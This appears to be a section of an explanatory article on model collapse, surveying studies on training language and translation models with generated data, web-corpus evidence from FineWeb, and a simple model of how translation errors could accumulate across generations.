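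*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) recommends keeping generated data considerably smaller than the original data to avoid collapse. After four years, the language in the example would have far more generated data than this allows. The recommendation comes from a simple statistical model of next-token prediction, so the exact limit may not apply to a large network.

Dohmatob and colleagues also tested GPT-2 on BabiStories, a collection similar to TinyStories and written by the language model Mixtral. They trained a generator on these stories, mixed its output with the originals and trained new models on the mixture. Moderate amounts of generated text slowed the usual improvement from more training data. The generated stories were good, and the researchers observed only this slowdown, though they expect an eventual plateau. They ran just one round of generation, so the experiment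 doesn't show whether damage builds up over repeated rounds.

### Disagreements about the word "collapse"

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, an increase without limit, the loss of rare content, and a change in how much a model gains from more data. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

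Schaeffer and colleagues predict that error will not rise catastrophically, but that models will lose some rare content at an unknown rate. They assume that datasets keep growing, that filters and generated text keep improving, and that new text is added to the old text instead of replacing it. These assumptions fit large English corpora better than languages with few human writers and poor machine translation. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on the study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so the two papers don't independently support each other.

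Total collapse occurs when a model can produce only one output. In a simple sampling model, the expected number of generations before this happens is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its variety, which means trillions of generations for web-scale data. But a rare expression can vanish in the first generation, so a language can lose idioms long before total collapse.

The question remains open as of 2026. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies a bell curve repeatedly fitted to a growing mixture of real and generated samples. It gives an exact condition under which the estimates stay accurate even as the share of real samples shrinks toward zero. This extends the case for accumulating data, but a bell curve has only an average and a spread to preserve.

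*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) argues that such approximations miss how rare content disappears. Real training involves a few rounds and a fixed stock of real data, so a guarantee about infinitely many rounds may have little use. The paper counts rare items directly and uses measurements from one generation to predict losses in later ones.

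*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers several models that learn from one another. In one example, three models train on each other's output, and a fourth trains on natural data plus text from one of the three. Even a large share of natural data may not protect the fourth model from collapse, although it would usually protect a model whose only synthetic data was its own output. The web is more like the four-model example, since it contains text from many translators and language models.

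### Does the web show the effect?

Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, an online article about the corpus of that name, compares Common Crawl snapshots by date. The team trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on each of 96 snapshots, using 27 billion tokens per model. Some snapshots led to much better benchmark scores than others, and the team could not explain why.

Models trained on the newest snapshots did well, although those snapshots probably contained more text written by language models. To estimate how much more, the team counted words and phrases that ChatGPT often used, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". The frequency of these terms stayed roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. Hugging Face concludes that the generated text did not drastically harm the models and may even have helped. It cautions that this result might not hold for much larger training runs.

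This is good evidence against sudden, severe damage to English models from the web of early 2024. It is weaker evidence about slower losses:

- The benchmarks mostly test common knowledge and reasoning, so a model could forget rare expressions without losing points.
- A new snapshot also contains many old pages, which would dilute any harm from new ones.
- Penedo and colleagues include repetition filters in the FineWeb pipeline, so the comparison reveals little about looped text.
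- The ChatGPT phrases are English and don't measure machine translation.

AI text has also become much more common since then. Visokay and colleagues estimate that sites with few links from other sites accounted for almost four-fifths of the increase between December 2021 and August 2026. Researchers could make a new comparison by training models on snapshots from 2019 and 2026, with the same mix of well-linked and poorly linked sites in each. They should also test rare words and names, which theory predicts models will lose first.

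### Translators that learn from translators

The same cycle can occur in translation if a developer trains a system on sentence pairs mined from the web and publishers then use that system to produce more web pages. The mined training data for M2M-100 probably included the output of older translation systems.

The harm should depend on the direction of translation. If a human-written English sentence is paired with its machine translation into Swahili, a system trained on that pair to translate into Swahili learns to imitate the earlier machine. When the same pair is used to train translation into English, the target is the human-written sentence, much as in back-translation. Damage should therefore build up mainly in translation into the smaller language, which is already the weaker direction.

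None of the collapse experiments described here trained a translation system or followed a low-resource language through several rounds. The distillation and back-translation studies covered earlier do use translation systems, but they measure only the effect of one system on the next, so they can't show whether errors would settle at a higher level or keep increasing over further rounds.

A simple calculation shows what would decide this. Let $e_t$ be the rate of some error in generation $t$, such as a loop or a wrongly translated idiom:

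$$e_{t+1} = a + k\,s\,e_t$$

Each new system makes the error at rate $a$ even without seeing it in training. Machine translations make up a share $s$ of its training data, and $k$ measures how strongly it picks up the error from them, after any filtering. If $ks$ is below 1, the overall error rate settles at $a/(1-ks)$ over successive systems. If $ks$ is 1 or more, the overall rate keeps growing for as long as the formula applies.

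If machine translations make up two-thirds of the data, as in the four-year example, errors would keep growing only if $k$ reached 1.5. Filters can keep $k$ low for long loops, but a fluent mistranslation passes them. A new system may reproduce that error as often as it appears in the training data, which means a $k$ of 1. The error would then settle at three times its original rate, or ten times if the machine-translated share rose to 90%.

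To measure $k$, researchers could choose a language with a small but reliable collection of human text and train translation systems on it over several rounds, adding each system's output to the data. After each round, they would count loops, mistranslated idioms and missing rare words in translations of the same held-out sentences. Repeating the experiment with a repetition filter would show whether loops and fluent errors build up at different speeds.
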